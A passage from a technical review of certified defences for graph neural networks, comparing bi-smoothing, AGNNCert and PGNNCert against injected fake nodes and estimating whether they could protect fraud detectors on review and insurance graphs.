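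The method then looks for the placement of links that would endanger the most targets. An exact search is infeasible for large attacks, so Lai and colleagues solve a simpler problem that allows fractions of a link. The simpler problem can only overestimate the damage, so the guarantee remains valid, although weaker than necessary. The computation took about a minute for 140 attack nodes.

They tested it on sets of 100 randomly chosen, correctly classified papers from Cora-ML. Each attack node could have up to six links.

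| Targets certified out of 100 | 20 attack nodes | 50 | 100 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, $p_e = 0.9$, $p_n = 0.8$ | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collectively, $p_e = 0.9$, $p_n = 0.8$ | 95 | 89 | 80 | 73 |
| Separately, $p_e = 0.9$, $p_n = 0.9$ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Collectively, $p_e = 0.9$, $p_n = 0.9$ | 98 | 95 | 90 | 86 |

The separate certificate covers every target until $q$ falls to one half, and then covers none. We would expect this if nearly all the copies contain the target without neighbours and therefore give the same prediction. The collective certificate's coverage declines gradually because the attacker runs out of links. It does slightly worse at small budgets because of the simplification, but a platform could calculate both certificates and use the better one.

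The advantage would probably be smaller for a fraud gang. Randomly chosen papers are mostly far apart, so an attacker has to divide the links among them, but a single new review can link to all ten of the gang's restaurant reviews. Even six links per attack node would cover more than half the gang.

### AGNNCert and PGNNCert

*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) splits the graph into a fixed number of parts instead of making random copies. The GNN classifies the target once in each part, and each classification counts as a vote. A hash function, which turns a node's identifier into a seemingly arbitrary but repeatable number, determines the split. Because the split isn't random, the guarantee has no chance of error.

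A simple version assigns each link to one part, so an attack node with 83 links could affect up to 83 votes. Li and Wang's better version treats each link as two one-way links and puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same part. Every part still contains all the nodes, but an attack node can pass information to other nodes in only one part, so it can change at most one vote, however many links it has.

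Changing one vote from fraud to benign reduces the lead by two. Apart from ties, a label is therefore safe against $m$ attack nodes if

$$m \le \frac{c_1 - c_2}{2}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. If 260 of 300 parts vote "fraud" and 40 vote "benign", the label is safe against more than 100 attack nodes. After an attack with 52, there would still be at least 208 votes for fraud.

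Li and Wang report certified accuracy of about 70% on node classification for up to 200 changes, where each added node counts as one change. The certified number of changes cannot exceed half the number of parts, so they must have used at least 400 parts. A paper in Cora-ML has about six links, which can lie in at most six parts, so most votes come from parts in which the target has no neighbours. As with bi-smoothing, a certificate for so many attack nodes on a sparse graph mostly reflects a model that uses only the target's own features.

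*Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to poisoning with a method called PGNNCert. It trains a separate model on each part, so an attack node can corrupt only one model. On Cora-ML with 60 parts, accuracy was 67.5% without an attack, and certified accuracy against 25 changes was 58.8%.

PGNNCert's guarantee holds only if attack nodes have no labels in the training data. An insurer that labeled every paid claim as benign and trained on those labels would lose the guarantee, because some of the gang's extra claims would be labeled too.

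Both methods cost up to 5 points of clean accuracy when the underlying model is a GCN.

| Clean accuracy (%) | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PubMed | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 73 | 66 | 86 | 81 |
| AGNNCert | 68 | 67 | 82 | 76 |
| PGNNCert | 68 | 67 | 85 | 81 |

They also multiply the computation by roughly the number of parts. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, AGNNCert with 80 parts took 107 seconds to classify the test nodes, compared with 1.1 seconds for the ordinary model. Bi-smoothing is even slower, and took almost 17 hours to compute its certificates on PubMed, compared with 43 seconds for AGNNCert.

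### Certified budgets and fraud budgets

Choi and colleagues' attacks on fraud detectors averaged between 19 and 52 attack nodes. The certificates cover attacks with that many nodes on citation graphs, but bi-smoothing does so only when each attack node has a few links. The table applies the published formulas to the average attacks. It assumes deletion rates of 0.9 and divides the links equally among the attack nodes, which is the least favourable division for bi-smoothing.

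| Graph | Attack nodes | Links per attack node | Probability that no injected link survives | Fraud votes needed with bi-smoothing | Lead needed with AGNNCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | 52 | 45 | 0.15 | no certificate possible | 104 votes |
| YelpChi | 25 | 83 | 0.23 | no certificate possible | 50 votes |
| LifeIns | 19 | 7 | 0.88 | 57% | 38 votes |

Bi-smoothing could certify detections on LifeIns, where attack nodes have few links, but not on the two denser graphs. The collective certificate gives a better limit for YelpChi because it counts only paths that lead to the target. Under that limit, the detection of a fake review is safe if the detector labels the review "fraud" in at least 87% of the copies. The collective certificate still gives no guarantee on GossipCop-S.

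AGNNCert looks more promising for dense graphs. With 100 parts, a YelpChi review with 168 links keeps an average of 1.7 neighbours in each part, so the votes could still be based partly on the graph. About 76 of the 100 parts would have to vote "fraud" to guarantee the label against 25 attack nodes. On LifeIns, a claim with 15 links would have no neighbours in at least 85 of the 100 parts.

If the platform retrains on the attacked graph, PGNNCert's published limit of 25 changes is roughly the size of the average attack on YelpChi and larger than the average attack on LifeIns, but only half the size of the average attack on GossipCop-S. Guarding against gangs with above-average budgets would also require certificates that cover more changes.

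### Certified accuracy when fraud is rare

None of these four studies tested a certificate on a fraud graph. AGNNCert and PGNNCert used Amazon data, but the task was to sort products into categories. GNNev's checks on fraud graphs did not cover injected nodes.

The closest test to platform fraud comes from Lai, Zhu and colleagues, who calculated a limit on the damage that fake users could do to a film recommender. Without an attack, 20.9% of its recommendations were films that the user had rated. Against any ten fake users with up to ten ratings each, the guaranteed share was only 1.8%, even though the system had 943 real users.

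Certified accuracy would also be a misleading measure on a fraud graph. A detector that labels every claim in LifeIns benign is right 99% of the time. No attack can change its labels, so its certified accuracy is 99% against any number of attack nodes, but it catches no fraud. A proper test would report the share of fraud nodes that the detector provably still catches and, separately, the share of honest nodes that it provably still passes.

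Voting could make the problem worse. When most copies or parts contain the target without its neighbours, a well-disguised fake review will look benign in most of them. The benign label will then win the vote by a wide margin, and the method will certify the wrong label.

A platform could counter this by flagging a review even when fewer than half the votes are for fraud. Under bi-smoothing, a review whose share of fraud votes is $p_f$ before an attack keeps a share of at least $q\,p_f$ afterward. On LifeIns, with $q = 0.88$ and a threshold of 20%, a fraudulent claim would provably stay flagged if 23% of the votes were for fraud before the attack. On YelpChi, where $q$ is only 0.23, a certificate would be possible but would require about 86% of the votes to be for fraud.

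The lower threshold would cause more false alarms and make honest reviews easier to attack. With $q = 0.23$, attack nodes could in the worst case control 77% of the votes on any review. A competitor might then add nodes to get a restaurant's genuine reviews flagged as fake.
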